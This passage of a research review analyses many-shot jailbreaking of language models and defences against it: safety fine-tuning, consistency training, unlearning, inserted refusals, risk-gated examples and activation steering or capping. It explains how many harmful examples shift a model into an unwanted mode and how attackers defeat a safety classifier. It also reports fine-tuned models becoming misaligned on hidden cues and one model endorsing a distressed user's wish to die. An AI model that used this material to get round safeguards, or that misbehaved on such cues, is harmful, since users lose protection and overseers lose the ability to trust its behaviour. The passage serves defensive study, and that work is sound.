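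Studies conflict on whether harmful examples weaken safety more than other text of the same length. Kim and colleagues found little advantage for harmful examples over other filler in tuned Llama models. Zhang and colleagues held the number of examples fixed, which keeps length roughly constant, and found that attack success rose with the share that were harmful. Their prompts were much shorter and had no neutral filler, so evidence may matter more than length in short prompts but less near the limit of the context window. A direct test would replace neutral text with harmful examples at several prompt lengths, in the same models, without a jailbreak instruction.

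Existing experiments only partly test whether harmful examples have less effect on a model with distance. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tested one safety example at the beginning, middle and end of a 32-shot prompt, but did not move the adversary's examples. Hadeliya and colleagues varied the position of the request, and found that agents did better when padding came before the task than after it. None of these experiments moved a fixed block of harmful examples through neutral text, which would be the best way to measure the effect of distance.

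If neutral text dilutes a safety instruction, a developer who measured the crossover length only in short prompts would overestimate the model's resistance in long ones, even if the neutral text added no evidence. Suppose the starting gap is 13.8 nats, the instruction widens it by 7, and each example would narrow it by 1.76 without a discount. With a discount exponent of one half, the crossover takes about 140 examples while the instruction has its full effect, and about 62, less than half as many, once neutral text has removed that effect entirely.

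## Training defences, and whether they change the starting odds or the evidence rate

A safety instruction in the prompt can lose its effect as the prompt grows. Training changes the model's parameters, which stay the same at every prompt length, so it is the more obvious place to look for a lasting defence. It can increase the number of adversarial examples needed to change the model's mode, either by lowering the starting odds of the unwanted mode or by reducing the evidence the model takes from each example. Lower starting odds only delay the change, but a low enough evidence rate could prevent it.

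### What it means to bring the modes closer

A developer can lengthen the crossover by shrinking the divergence, but there are several ways to do this and they have very different consequences. Split an adversarial text into the transcript $c$, which the adversary supplies, and the reply $a$ that follows it. The divergence over the whole text is then a sum, with both averages taken over text from the unwanted mode:

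$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P_-(c)}{P_+(c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P_-(a\mid c)}{P_+(a\mid c)}\right]$$

The first term is the evidence in the transcript, and the second is the difference in behaviour, which is the reason to have a wanted mode.

Training could lengthen the crossover by making the two modes' answers more alike. In the worked example, changing the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3 raises the crossover length from 8 to 41, but the wanted mode then misbehaves in 30% of ordinary replies instead of 10%. The developer could instead improve only the unwanted mode. If that mode gave the telltale answer 20% of the time instead of 90%, $D$ would be 0.044 nats and the crossover would take about 310 examples. That would be a fine result, but it requires fixing the unwanted mode's behaviour, which is the original problem of safety training.

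The transcript term can shrink by itself. Suppose a small share $\epsilon$ of the wanted mode's texts open with a faked transcript, worded just as the unwanted mode would word it, and then continue with a refusal. The wanted mode then gives any such transcript at least $\epsilon$ times the probability that the unwanted mode gives it, so

$$\ln\frac{P_-(c)}{P_+(c)} \le \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

however many examples the transcript contains. With an $\epsilon$ of one in a thousand, the evidence can never exceed 6.9 nats. A starting gap of 13.8 nats would never close, and the model's replies to ordinary prompts would not have to change. There may still be an indirect cost, because a model that learns to disregard some examples could start to disregard useful ones.

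A developer could also try to remove the unwanted mode. Removing it would set $w$ to zero and make the crossover length infinite, but the model would also lose whatever else depended on that mode, such as the ability to write a convincing villain.

### Training that raises the starting point

Anil and colleagues tracked how the many-shot curve changed during standard supervised and reinforcement learning. The intercept rose, but the slope did not get shallower. They then trained models specifically against the attack, using a supervised dataset that covered all eight combinations of harmless or harmful example questions, example answers and final questions, and always ended with a harmless answer. The training prompts contained one to ten examples. In tests with up to 30 examples, the intercept was higher and the slope was almost the same.

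The reinforcement learning version used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts of up to ten examples, so that harmful replies earned a low score. The result was the same, and the floor $K$ did not move much either. The ten-example limit is a poor explanation for this, because the tests included prompts of one to ten examples, where the curve should at least have flattened.

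The supervised training taught the model to give harmless answers by default, so harmless examples no longer made such answers more likely. It did not teach the model to disregard harmful examples, which still made harmful answers more likely.

The slope on a log-log plot measures proportional change, so the evidence rate can change while the slope stays the same. Under the power law with an exponent of 0.5 and a floor of zero, if $C$ is 4, going from one shot to four lowers the negative log-likelihood from 4 nats to 2. If training doubles $C$, the same shots lower it from 8 nats to 4. For an unlikely one-word answer, this drop almost equals the rise in log-odds, so the same examples provide about twice as much evidence after training. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' conjecture about preference training. Training still helps under this law, because it raises the number of shots needed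 for even odds from 33 to 133.

The measure is also flawed, because the targeted tests used long answers, whose likelihood depends mostly on wording. The harmless test answers also became less likely during reinforcement learning, which Anil and colleagues attribute to a shift in how the model wrote. Part of the rise in the harmful intercept may have the same cause. They checked whether a change in the randomness of sampling could explain the rise, and found its effect too small. The slope is hard to interpret too, because there is no reason to expect safety training to stop a model from learning the style of the examples, and that learning could hide a real fall in the evidence for complying.

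A higher intercept can be a sufficient defence when the context window is limited. Suppose an attack originally needs 128 shots, and a developer wants to raise that above the 2,700 or so that fit in GPT-6 Astra's input. If the floor is zero, $C$ must rise 4.6-fold for an exponent of 0.5, 2.1-fold for 0.25 and only 1.4-fold for 0.1. But Anil and colleagues note that the largest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. Keeping up with that 2,500-fold increase would take a 50-fold rise in $C$ for an exponent of 0.5, and a sevenfold rise for 0.25.

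Arora and colleagues tested more directly whether training changes only the prior weights. They took small models trained on five artificial sources and trained them further on text from one of them. Past a certain amount of data, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to that source, and larger models needed more data to reach this point. Smaller amounts of training changed the prior strongly but left the models' knowledge of the other four sources largely intact, so examples in the prompt could still get the models to imitate those sources.

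Preference training used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one text in a pair over the other. It had a broader effect, making typical text from every source less probable, even the favoured one. The Bayesian law also fit worse, with an average error of 0.085, compared with 0.070 after supervised training and 0.028 after pre-training. The fitted priors are therefore least trustworthy for preference training, the method most like real safety training.

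Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version had lower fitted priors for harmful requests and for three unpleasant personality traits, but with enough examples the unwanted mode still took over. They conclude that instruction tuning only changes the prior. This is plausible for the personality traits, where the law fits the curves closely, but much less secure for harmful requests, where the fit was poor. The tuned model also generally learned better from examples than the base model did, except on harmful requests, so tuning may have reduced the evidence rate for the requests it targets.

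### Training that flattens the curve

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tested two defences, input cleaning and fine-tuning. Input cleaning strips out the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so an adversary has to invent substitutes. The fine-tuning used about 4,000 texts, a mixture of many-shot attacks, ordinary conversations and number puzzles. Half of the attacks used the real markers and half used invented ones. Every attack ended with a refusal or a polite reply, and they trained the model only on that ending.

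The table gives the slope and, in brackets, the intercept of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of an inappropriate answer's average negative log-likelihood per token. The slope is the change each time the number of shots (bad examples) doubles. A positive slope means that more bad examples made the inappropriate answer less likely.

| Defence | Harmful requests 1 | Harmful requests 2 | Harmful requests 3 | Insults |
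|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input cleaning | −0.022 (0.05) | −0.003 (0.18) | −0.007 (0.19) | −0.013 (0.37) |
| Fine-tuning | −0.011 (0.10) | +0.010 (0.16) | +0.002 (0.16) | +0.001 (0.35) |
| Both | −0.013 (0.10) | +0.003 (0.21) | +0.001 (0.18) | +0.005 (0.37) |

Cleaning made the slope shallower than the undefended model's on all three sets of harmful requests, but not on insults. Fine-tuning flattened the slope further and removed the decline in three sets. Its intercepts are no higher than those for cleaning, except on the first set, so its advantage over cleaning is mostly in the slope. The second and third sets came from sources outside the training data, so memorised refusals are an unlikely explanation.

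The model's actual replies also improved. When the model's prompt contained 48 bad examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 56% of its replies to the first set appropriate before fine-tuning and 98% after. For insults, the figure rose from 4% to 100%. Cleaning alone raised the figure to at least 99% for all three sets of harmful requests, but only to 27% for insults.

Ackerman and Panickssery think the invented markers explain why their fine-tuning changed the slope when earlier attempts had not. They report that without those texts, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Their explanation is reasonable and fits the idea of a wanted mode that expects faked transcripts. But their study also differed from the earlier one in using a different model, a per-token measure, and training attacks of up to 49 examples for harmful requests and 65 for insults. They showed that a model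 can learn to disregard transcripts of the lengths it trained on, but their tests stopped at 48 examples, so it is unclear what happens at 500.

They extrapolate the curve for the first set, the only one that still fell after fine-tuning, and estimate that jailbreaks would start at about 256 shots. That many shots would take around 32,000 tokens, which is roughly four times their 8,192-token window but less than 4% of GPT-6 Astra's input limit. An adversary could therefore easily reach that point in a current model that followed the same curve.

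Cleaning may do less for larger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model failed to follow the invented markers. Anil and colleagues replaced the markers with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange", and found that over the first few exchanges the model's internal representations of those words came to resemble those of the real markers, even when the conversation began with the wrong speaker. A model that can do this will recognise a faked conversation even without the official markers.

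The fine-tuned model could still learn from harmless examples. It did as well as the original on a task that required inferring from up to 64 examples that ones and zeros stood for "odds" and "evens". It refused fewer harmless requests than before, and it scored 7.73 out of 10 on a standard conversation test, against 7.85 for the original, which is well within the noise. Its style was worse in long, friendly conversations, where the Claude judge preferred the original model's reply 52% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 23%, though it found both appropriate when it saw them separately.

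In another experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict the bad answers in the faked conversations. This nearly makes both modes equally likely to produce the transcript, and it flattened the curves very well. They abandoned the method as too dangerous, because a model trained to predict bad answers might learn to give them.

### Training for the same reply with and without the attack

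Ackerman and Panickssery needed a suitable reply for every attack, whereas consistency training uses the model's own answers. The developer records how the model answers a plain request, then trains it to give the same answer when the request includes extra material that should make no difference. If this worked perfectly, the extra material would carry no evidence about the mode.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two forms of consistency training on Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One trains the model to produce the same words for two versions of a prompt, and the other trains its internal activity to be the same over the text the two prompts share. Both reduced the model's tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer, and matching the words worked better against jailbreaks, which wrapped a request in something like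 a role-play. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses a similar design, with 100 harmful requests and their rewritten versions for training and another 100 for testing. These wrappers contain no long run of examples, so neither experiment gives direct evidence about the crossover length.

The closest test comes from Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, who used the persona attack of Berczi and colleagues, in which harmless biographical facts lead a model to speak as a harmful character. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200 prompts that contained 4 to 32 facts about Hitler, with the model's own answers to the bare questions as targets. Then they tested it on 44 characters, 43 of them new to the training. These are the results with 32 facts in the prompt, where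 the alignment score runs from 0 to 100:

| What the training matches | Harmful characters adopted | Alignment, harmful characters | Benign characters adopted | Alignment, benign characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| The words of the reply | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Attention weights | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
| Activity inside the feed-forward layers | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |
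| Activity passed between layers | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |

Training on the words of the reply removed the effect at every number of facts tested, and it worked equally well when the training facts were about Gandhi. The model had evidently learned not to take on any character from biographical facts. This is the expected result if training makes the facts uninformative about the assistant's mode, and lowering the prior on one villain could not produce it alone.

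The trained model also stopped adopting the personas of Einstein and Shakespeare, which some users would want it to do. Gautam and colleagues count the method as preserving benign behaviour because the alignment scores stayed high, but a model that ignored the facts altogether would also score highly.

The column of zeros is weaker evidence than it seems. There were only six answers about identity for each of the 24 harmful characters, or 144 in total, so a true rate of 2% could still have produced a zero. No test prompt was longer than the longest training prompt. The appendix lists only 16 facts for each character, so it is unclear what a prompt with 32 different facts contained.

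Training a model to be consistent in one situation can make it behave worse in another. Gautam and colleagues used the same method to train a model to stay calm when users kept rejecting its answers, then gave it facts about five harmful people. When the facts came before the question, the trained model's average alignment score was 62.5, against 52.6 for the original model. When the facts came after the question, the trained model scored 48.0, against 77.8 for the original. They suggest that the model had learned to be cooperative, and so went along with what looked like an instruction to play a part. Their results on whether this calmness training affects jailbreaks need checking, because one table lists 0.49 before training and 0.87 after as rates of successful attack, while another lists the same two numbers as rates of refusal.

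### Removing the mode

If the unwanted behaviour never appeared in the training data, its prior weight might be zero. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pre-training data. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge, and tampering did not easily restore it. Filtering did not give the same durable protection against toxic language or compliance with harmful requests.

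The difference makes sense because a laboratory method is specific information, while compliance is a general pattern. A model that has never seen the method cannot recover it from examples that leave it out. But ordinary text is full of people answering the questions they were asked, and a model needs that pattern to be useful. Filtering therefore protects against an adversary who lacks the information, even if the prompt changes the model's mode, but it does little to prevent that change. The paper also cites earlier speculation that a model may need some exposure to harmful behaviour to resist it.

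Unlearning tries to remove knowledge or behaviour after training. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tried several ways of restoring forgotten material in Yi-6B, including putting five examples of it in the prompt. Accuracy stayed at practically zero, compared with about 79% before unlearning. This is encouraging, but five examples are too few to show that a mode is gone. A mode with a prior weight of one in a trillion would start 27.6 nats behind. At 1.76 nats per example, reaching the crossover would take 16 examples with no discount and nearly 250 with a discount exponent of one half.

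Other work suggests that unlearning often leaves the knowledge in place. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that unlearning mainly shifts a model's focus away from certain key words. Emphasising those words in the prompt, without changing the parameters, recovered about twice as much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge as a method that repeatedly sampled answers. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) cites earlier studies in which examples in the prompt brought back forgotten knowledge.

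Even if training reduced a mode's weight to zero, the model might rebuild that mode from examples in its context. The theory treats the modes as a fixed list, but models can also learn tasks they are unlikely to have practised, such as turning ones and zeros into "odds" and "evens", from examples. The number of examples needed to rebuild a deleted mode would have to be calculated differently from $N^*$, and the starting gap would not determine it.

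### Cues that bring a suppressed mode back

Developers usually test whether training has suppressed a mode by asking the model ordinary questions, but the results can be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of harmless conversations and insecure code, which by itself makes these models broadly misaligned. The resulting models looked safe on standard questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. But when a short system prompt asked for the answer in a coding template, GPT-4o trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming 22.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time.

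For GPT-4o, that is a rise of at least 4.3 nats in the log-odds of a misaligned answer, from a few lines of text. Increasing the number of examples from 8 to 128 raised the log-odds of a deceptive answer from Claude 2.0 by 4.5 nats. The models and behaviours differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a single well-chosen cue can have about as much effect as adding over a hundred examples.

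Bayes' rule gives a simple explanation. In the training mixture, code appeared with the bad behaviour and hardly ever with the good, so a coding template is far more likely under the unwanted mode, and its absence is evidence for the wanted one. The prior weight measured on ordinary questions already includes the evidence from that absence, so it is a poor guide to how the model behaves when the template is present. The template shows that, at least for fine-tuned models, a rare phrase can add almost nothing to $D$ but close most of the gap when it occurs.

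The cue can be a topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip instead.

Later training on good behaviour helped more than mixing did. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, its rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on standard questions. With the coding template, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it.

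The third remedy they tested was inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the bad training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction rather than with its normal character. The instruction explains the behaviour away, but it also becomes a cue for it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on facts about Hitler's life in a distinctive format, and it then identified itself as Hitler in 31% of its answers in that format. When the training included an inoculation prompt about role-play, most of the models almost never did so. Using the same prompt at test time brought the rate close to 100%. Even a system prompt that gave the opposite instruction produced substantial rates, presumably because it shared so many words with the original.

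Training a model on its own outputs reduced misalignment in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When they tested the model with the same prompt, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt had no measurable effect on the model trained on its own answers. Using self-written answers did not help Qwen3-32B.

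All of these models were deliberately trained on bad data, so they are not evidence that ordinary safety training leaves similar cues behind. But they show that a model can rarely misbehave in standard tests and still need very little context to start misbehaving again.

Consistency training can stop a cue from triggering misaligned behaviour if the developer knows the cue. Gautam and colleagues took inoculated versions of two Qwen models and one Llama model and trained them to answer with the inoculation prompt as they did without it. Misaligned answers to the prompt fell to nearly zero, and paraphrases of it lost most of their effect. The researchers had the exact prompt to train against, but a developer would first have to discover a cue that entered the training data by accident.

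## Defences applied while the model runs

Developers have to anticipate what an adversary will write when they train a model, but they can also act after the prompt arrives by changing a term in the running total of evidence for the unwanted mode. Adding text to the prompt, such as examples of refusals, supplies evidence against that mode. Shifting the model's internal activity lowers the mode's starting log-odds.

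In theory, a fixed amount of counter-evidence only delays the shift into the unwanted mode, because an adversary can outweigh it with more examples. The length of the delay depends on how much counter-evidence one refusal provides, and measured values range from about 0.014 to 3.7 nats.

### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

Anil and colleagues tested two defences against many-shot prompts on Claude 2.0. In the first, they asked the model 20 other harmful questions, checked by hand that it had refused to answer, and placed these exchanges before the adversary's text. In the second, they added a paragraph at the start warning that the question might be a trick, and a one-line reminder of the model's principles after the final request. Against attacks with 205 harmful examples, the refusals cut the success rate from 61% to 54%, and the warnings cut it to 2%. The pattern was similar for shorter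 attacks.

(The main text describes the test requests as deceptive ones, while the appendix describes 256 requests from all the categories. The appendix is probably right, since 61% is close to the 59% average of the four categories at 205 shots and well below the 73% for deception.)

The 20 refusals lowered the log-odds by 0.29 nats in total, or 0.014 each. A harmful example added only about 0.009 nats between 64 and 128 shots, so the refusals' small effect is compatible with a sum in which every example in a long prompt counts for little. The two warnings together lowered the log-odds by 4.3 nats. They were instructions rather than examples, and one came last, but Anil and colleagues did not test them separately. A warning may also weaken the adversary's evidence directly, by raising the probability of a trick, and so of a faked transcript, under the wanted mode.

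*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* goes further with a defence called SafeEnd, which adds one refusal after the adversary's request. The refusal is always the same: a question about getting past security checks, and two sentences declining to help. These are the success rates of many-shot attacks on requests from HarmBench, as judged by a safety classifier:

| Model | No defence | SafeEnd |
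|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

Llama's rate was 25% and 28% with two defences that fine-tune the model, and 55% with another that inserts ten safety examples. The paper labels all these figures as 32-shot results, but elsewhere it gives Llama's 63.5% as the rate at 64 shots and Qwen's 39.5% as the rate at 256 shots, so the attack lengths in the table are uncertain.

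SafeEnd's developers also moved the refusal to other places in the prompt. The next table compares their results with those for Claude 2.0:

| Added text | Model | Success before | Success after | Fall in log-odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 refusals at the start | Claude 2.0 | 61% | 54% | 0.3 |
| Warnings at the start and end | Claude 2.0 | 61% | 2% | 4.3 |
| One refusal at the start | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 58.0% | 0.2 |
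| One refusal in the middle | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 42.5% | 0.9 |
| One refusal at the end | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 3.7 |

### Why a plain sum fails

A refusal at the end of the prompt lowered the log-odds 16 times as much as the same refusal at the start. On AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, the ratio was about 14. These results don't fit a plain sum, in which the order of the examples makes no difference.

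For Qwen, going from 32 to 256 harmful examples raised the log-odds by 0.84 nats, while a single refusal lowered them by about 2.9, enough to offset hundreds of the later harmful examples. This is consistent with the evidence from each example adding up, because one example can outweigh many others if its form makes it strong evidence. If the complying mode refuses 1% of requests and the wanted mode refuses 95%, one refusal adds 4.6 nats of evidence for the wanted mode. But simple addition can't explain an identical refusal adding 3.7 nats in one place and 0.2 in another.

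With SafeEnd, the attack success rate against Qwen stayed below 3.5% from 32 to 256 shots. This doesn't rule out a constant reduction either, because subtracting 2.9 nats at every shot count would give about 1.5% at 32 shots and 3.5% at 256, which is hard to distinguish from the reported results.

When the refusal is added at the end of the prompt, it comes after the adversary's request, so the model may treat that request as already past and respond to something else. A classifier would count any harmless response as a success for the defence, which could explain why SafeEnd cut the success rate of two multi-turn attacks to exactly 0.0% in all four models. However, the added refusal only lowered Llama's score on school mathematics from 78.1 to 77.8, and a model that had lost track of the question would have done much worse. The paper didn't test placing the refusal just before the final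 request, which would have settled whether this happened.

The start and middle placements don't have this problem, because both come before the request. The refusal still had 3.7 times as much effect in the middle as at the start, so position matters, though the size of the effect at the very end is less certain.

The paper's theory doesn't predict this. It treats each example as a small step of fine-tuning, and a refusal as an unusually large step because safety training has concentrated refusals in one region of the model's internal state. But its formula for the total displacement adds up the steps, so their order makes no difference. The formula also divides that sum by the number of examples, so a longer run of similar examples would push the model no further.

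An ideal reader who accepts that writers can switch modes might well treat a final refusal as a sign that the wanted mode had returned. Developers can use this by having software add text after the adversary has finished writing. Adding text last may help less with reasoning models, since Xue and colleagues found that reasoning led models to weigh early and late letters almost equally.

Zhang and colleagues found a small effect when they spread harmful examples over several turns, and on GPT-5.4, too, the success rate fell by only one to five percentage points. This doesn't contradict the results for SafeEnd, because the experiment didn't test whether a refusal counts for more when it comes later. It changed how the examples were divided into messages, but all of them were harmful and came before the final request.

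### Benign examples behind a gate

Zhang and colleagues also add counter-evidence late in the context, but only for prompts that look risky. Adding eight benign examples to every prompt had lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on ordinary tasks from 72.1 to 70.4, and the smallest model they tested lost about three points.

Their defence uses a separate classifier to give each prompt a risk score between 0 and 1. The system passes prompts that score below a lower threshold through unchanged and refuses those that score above an upper threshold. For scores in between, it inserts five benign examples just before the final request. A small network learns both thresholds from harmless and harmful prompts, balancing correct answers to the harmless ones against refusals of the harmful ones.

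These are the results for text attacks with eight harmful examples on Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Defence | Attack success | Score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 72.1 |
| Benign examples in every prompt | 36.5% | 70.3 |
| Gate with refusals only | 45.1% | – |
| Gate with benign examples only | 30.1% | – |
| Full gate | 24.4% | 71.5 |

The benign examples account for most of the reduction in successful attacks. The gate refused 21.5% of the attacks outright, but this lowered the success rate by only eight points, so about 37% of the refused attacks would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 53% of all attacks. The prompts that scored highest on the classifier were evidently not the ones most likely to work.

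In the table, the gate without its refusals did six points better than adding benign examples to every prompt. This is puzzling because, without refusals, the gate can only withhold those examples, so it should do no better. The conditions must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the benign examples themselves, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

At face value, the five gated benign examples lowered the log-odds by 0.96 nats. Increasing the number of harmful examples from eight to 12 had raised the log-odds by about 0.09 nats per example. At that rate, an adversary could cancel the effect of the benign examples with about 11 more harmful ones, which would easily fit in a current context window.

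Attackers can also get around the defence by targeting its classifier. When Zhang and colleagues optimised the text attacks to lower the risk score too, the success rate rose from 24.4% to 45.2%, undoing almost three quarters of the improvement. Hardening the classifier reduced the success rate to 39.2%. Safety classifiers in general miss more many-shot prompts as the prompts get longer, so a defence tested against eight examples may work less well against hundreds.

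The defence also has trouble with attacks that draw on several categories of harm. In an illustration with a single request, it stopped an attack whose examples came from two categories, but neither it nor any rival defence stopped one that used four. Zhang and colleagues suggest matching the benign examples to the type of harm, but they didn't do this because it would make the classifier more complex and expensive to train. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) does something similar by searching a large collection for safety examples that suit the attack. In simulations of jailbreaks found in the wild, four examples brought the average attack success rate below 10% across Llama 3.1, Qwen and Mistral models.

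### Shifting the model's activity

Zhang and colleagues say that a developer can change the prior only by retraining. But activation steering in effect changes it without retraining, because it changes the starting log-odds in Bigelow and colleagues' formula.

Suppose the starting gap is 13.8 nats and a steering vector doubles it by adding another 13.8. For the distant modes in the worked example, the crossover moves from 8 examples to 16 if every example counts equally, and from 62 to about 246 with a discount exponent of one half. The same vector therefore protects better against an adversary whose later examples count for less.

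Steering held up in the padding experiment, but a constant shift is still only a delay, because enough evidence will eventually outweigh it.

### The Assistant Axis

To steer a model towards good behaviour in general, a developer needs a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to its usual character. Lu and colleagues derived one from their recordings of three models in 275 roles. Each model gave 1,200 replies in each role, and another model judged how fully each reply played the part. The researchers averaged the internal activity over the replies for each role, and over the replies in the model's default character. The direction is the default average minus the average of the fully played roles.

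Lu and colleagues tested the effect of adding a vector in the Assistant direction on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Without this steering, between 65% and 89% of the jailbreaks produced harmful answers, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions came without a persona. As expected, steering lowered the rate substantially. The steered models usually still answered, but with harmless suggestions.

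The axis is one useful direction, but there may be others. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar contrast between assistant and role-play settings, but uses it only as a measuring scale.

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to track models through ordinary conversations, in which three frontier models took turns playing the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each kind of subject. The models drifted in emotional and self-reflective conversations without any jailbreak attempt. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B came to endorse a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

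Moving away from the Assistant persona makes harmful answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them. A model's position after one turn correlated with its rate of harmful answers on the next turn (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

The finding that coding keeps models in character may not hold for much longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that some models drifted substantially during long coding sessions, mainly in how they described themselves and in their style. A single example of the intended style largely restored that style across 23 models. But the example did no better than a placebo with the same structure on one test of following format rules, so the improvement there did not come from evidence about the assistant's character.

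Lu and colleagues provide some further evidence that recent text matters most. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis. This is only suggestive, because messages in a conversation tend to share a subject and the analysis did not control for earlier ones.

Ordinary requests can also return a model to the Assistant range. A series of how-to questions did this after Qwen 3 32B had taken on the role of a broker who helps with insider trading. The model then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, although it had consistently complied before the questions.

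### A floor instead of a shift

A constant shift moves the model even when it is already behaving well. Lu and colleagues instead set a floor, in a method they call activation capping. Write $h$ for the internal activity at one layer, $v$ for the Assistant direction (scaled to length 1) and $\tau$ for the floor. The method replaces $h$ with

$$h + \max\left(\tau - \langle h, v\rangle,\ 0\right)v$$

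Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the model's position along the axis. The method changes nothing unless this position is below $\tau$, in which case it adds just enough of $v$ to bring it up to $\tau$.

They set the floor at the 25th percentile of positions across 912,000 replies, close to the average for the default Assistant. Capping a single layer did little, so they capped eight of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. Harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Overall, scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some settings raised a few slightly. In the conversation with the distressed user, the capped Llama recognised the signs of serious distress.

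The defence is probably a little less effective than these numbers suggest, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they tested it on. Even a 60% reduction would leave a success rate of about 26% if the original rate was 65%, or 35% if it was 89%.

Capping could do more against many-shot prompts than a constant shift. If the model's position on the axis tracked the log-odds of the unwanted mode, capping would limit those log-odds, and with a low enough limit no number of examples would reach the crossover. But a many-shot prompt may not push the model far along this axis, because its examples show an assistant complying in its usual manner, whereas in persona jailbreaks the user asks the model to become someone else. The model could stay at the Assistant end of the axis and still come to answer every request. Testing a capped model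 with increasing numbers of harmful examples would show whether capping limits the log-odds.

### Costs

SafeEnd seems to cause little over-refusal. On harmless questions worded to resemble harmful ones, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, compared with 28.0% for one of the fine-tuned versions. On another set of harmless questions, Qwen 2.5 7B's rate doubled, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%. Anil and colleagues did not test whether the warnings that produced the fall to 2% also made Claude 2.0 less useful.

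The effect on in-context learning is harder to judge, because general benchmarks don't test how well a defended model learns a new task from dozens of harmless examples. Anil and colleagues suspect that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning rely on the same mechanisms, in which case blocking the jailbreaks could also impair the learning. Zhang and colleagues leave the user's own examples in place for this reason, but they do not measure the benefit. Capping may also make the model worse at playing characters that users sometimes want, such as a ghost or a pirate, and the four capability tests would not detect this.

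Most of these methods add little delay. SafeEnd took about 0.05 seconds on a 64-shot prompt, and inserting ten safety examples took about 0.3 seconds. The gate increased response time by 9% to 18%, with the smallest relative increase in the largest model. Capping needs only a simple calculation at a few layers, but the developer must have access to the model's internal activity.

Having the model reason for longer is a defence that takes more computation. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested many-shot attacks on models that reason before they answer. On mathematics problems, the success rate of an attack of fixed size tended to zero as the models used more computation. Larger attacks succeeded more often at a given amount of computation, so a developer who relies on this defence has to increase the model's reasoning as the adversary adds examples.
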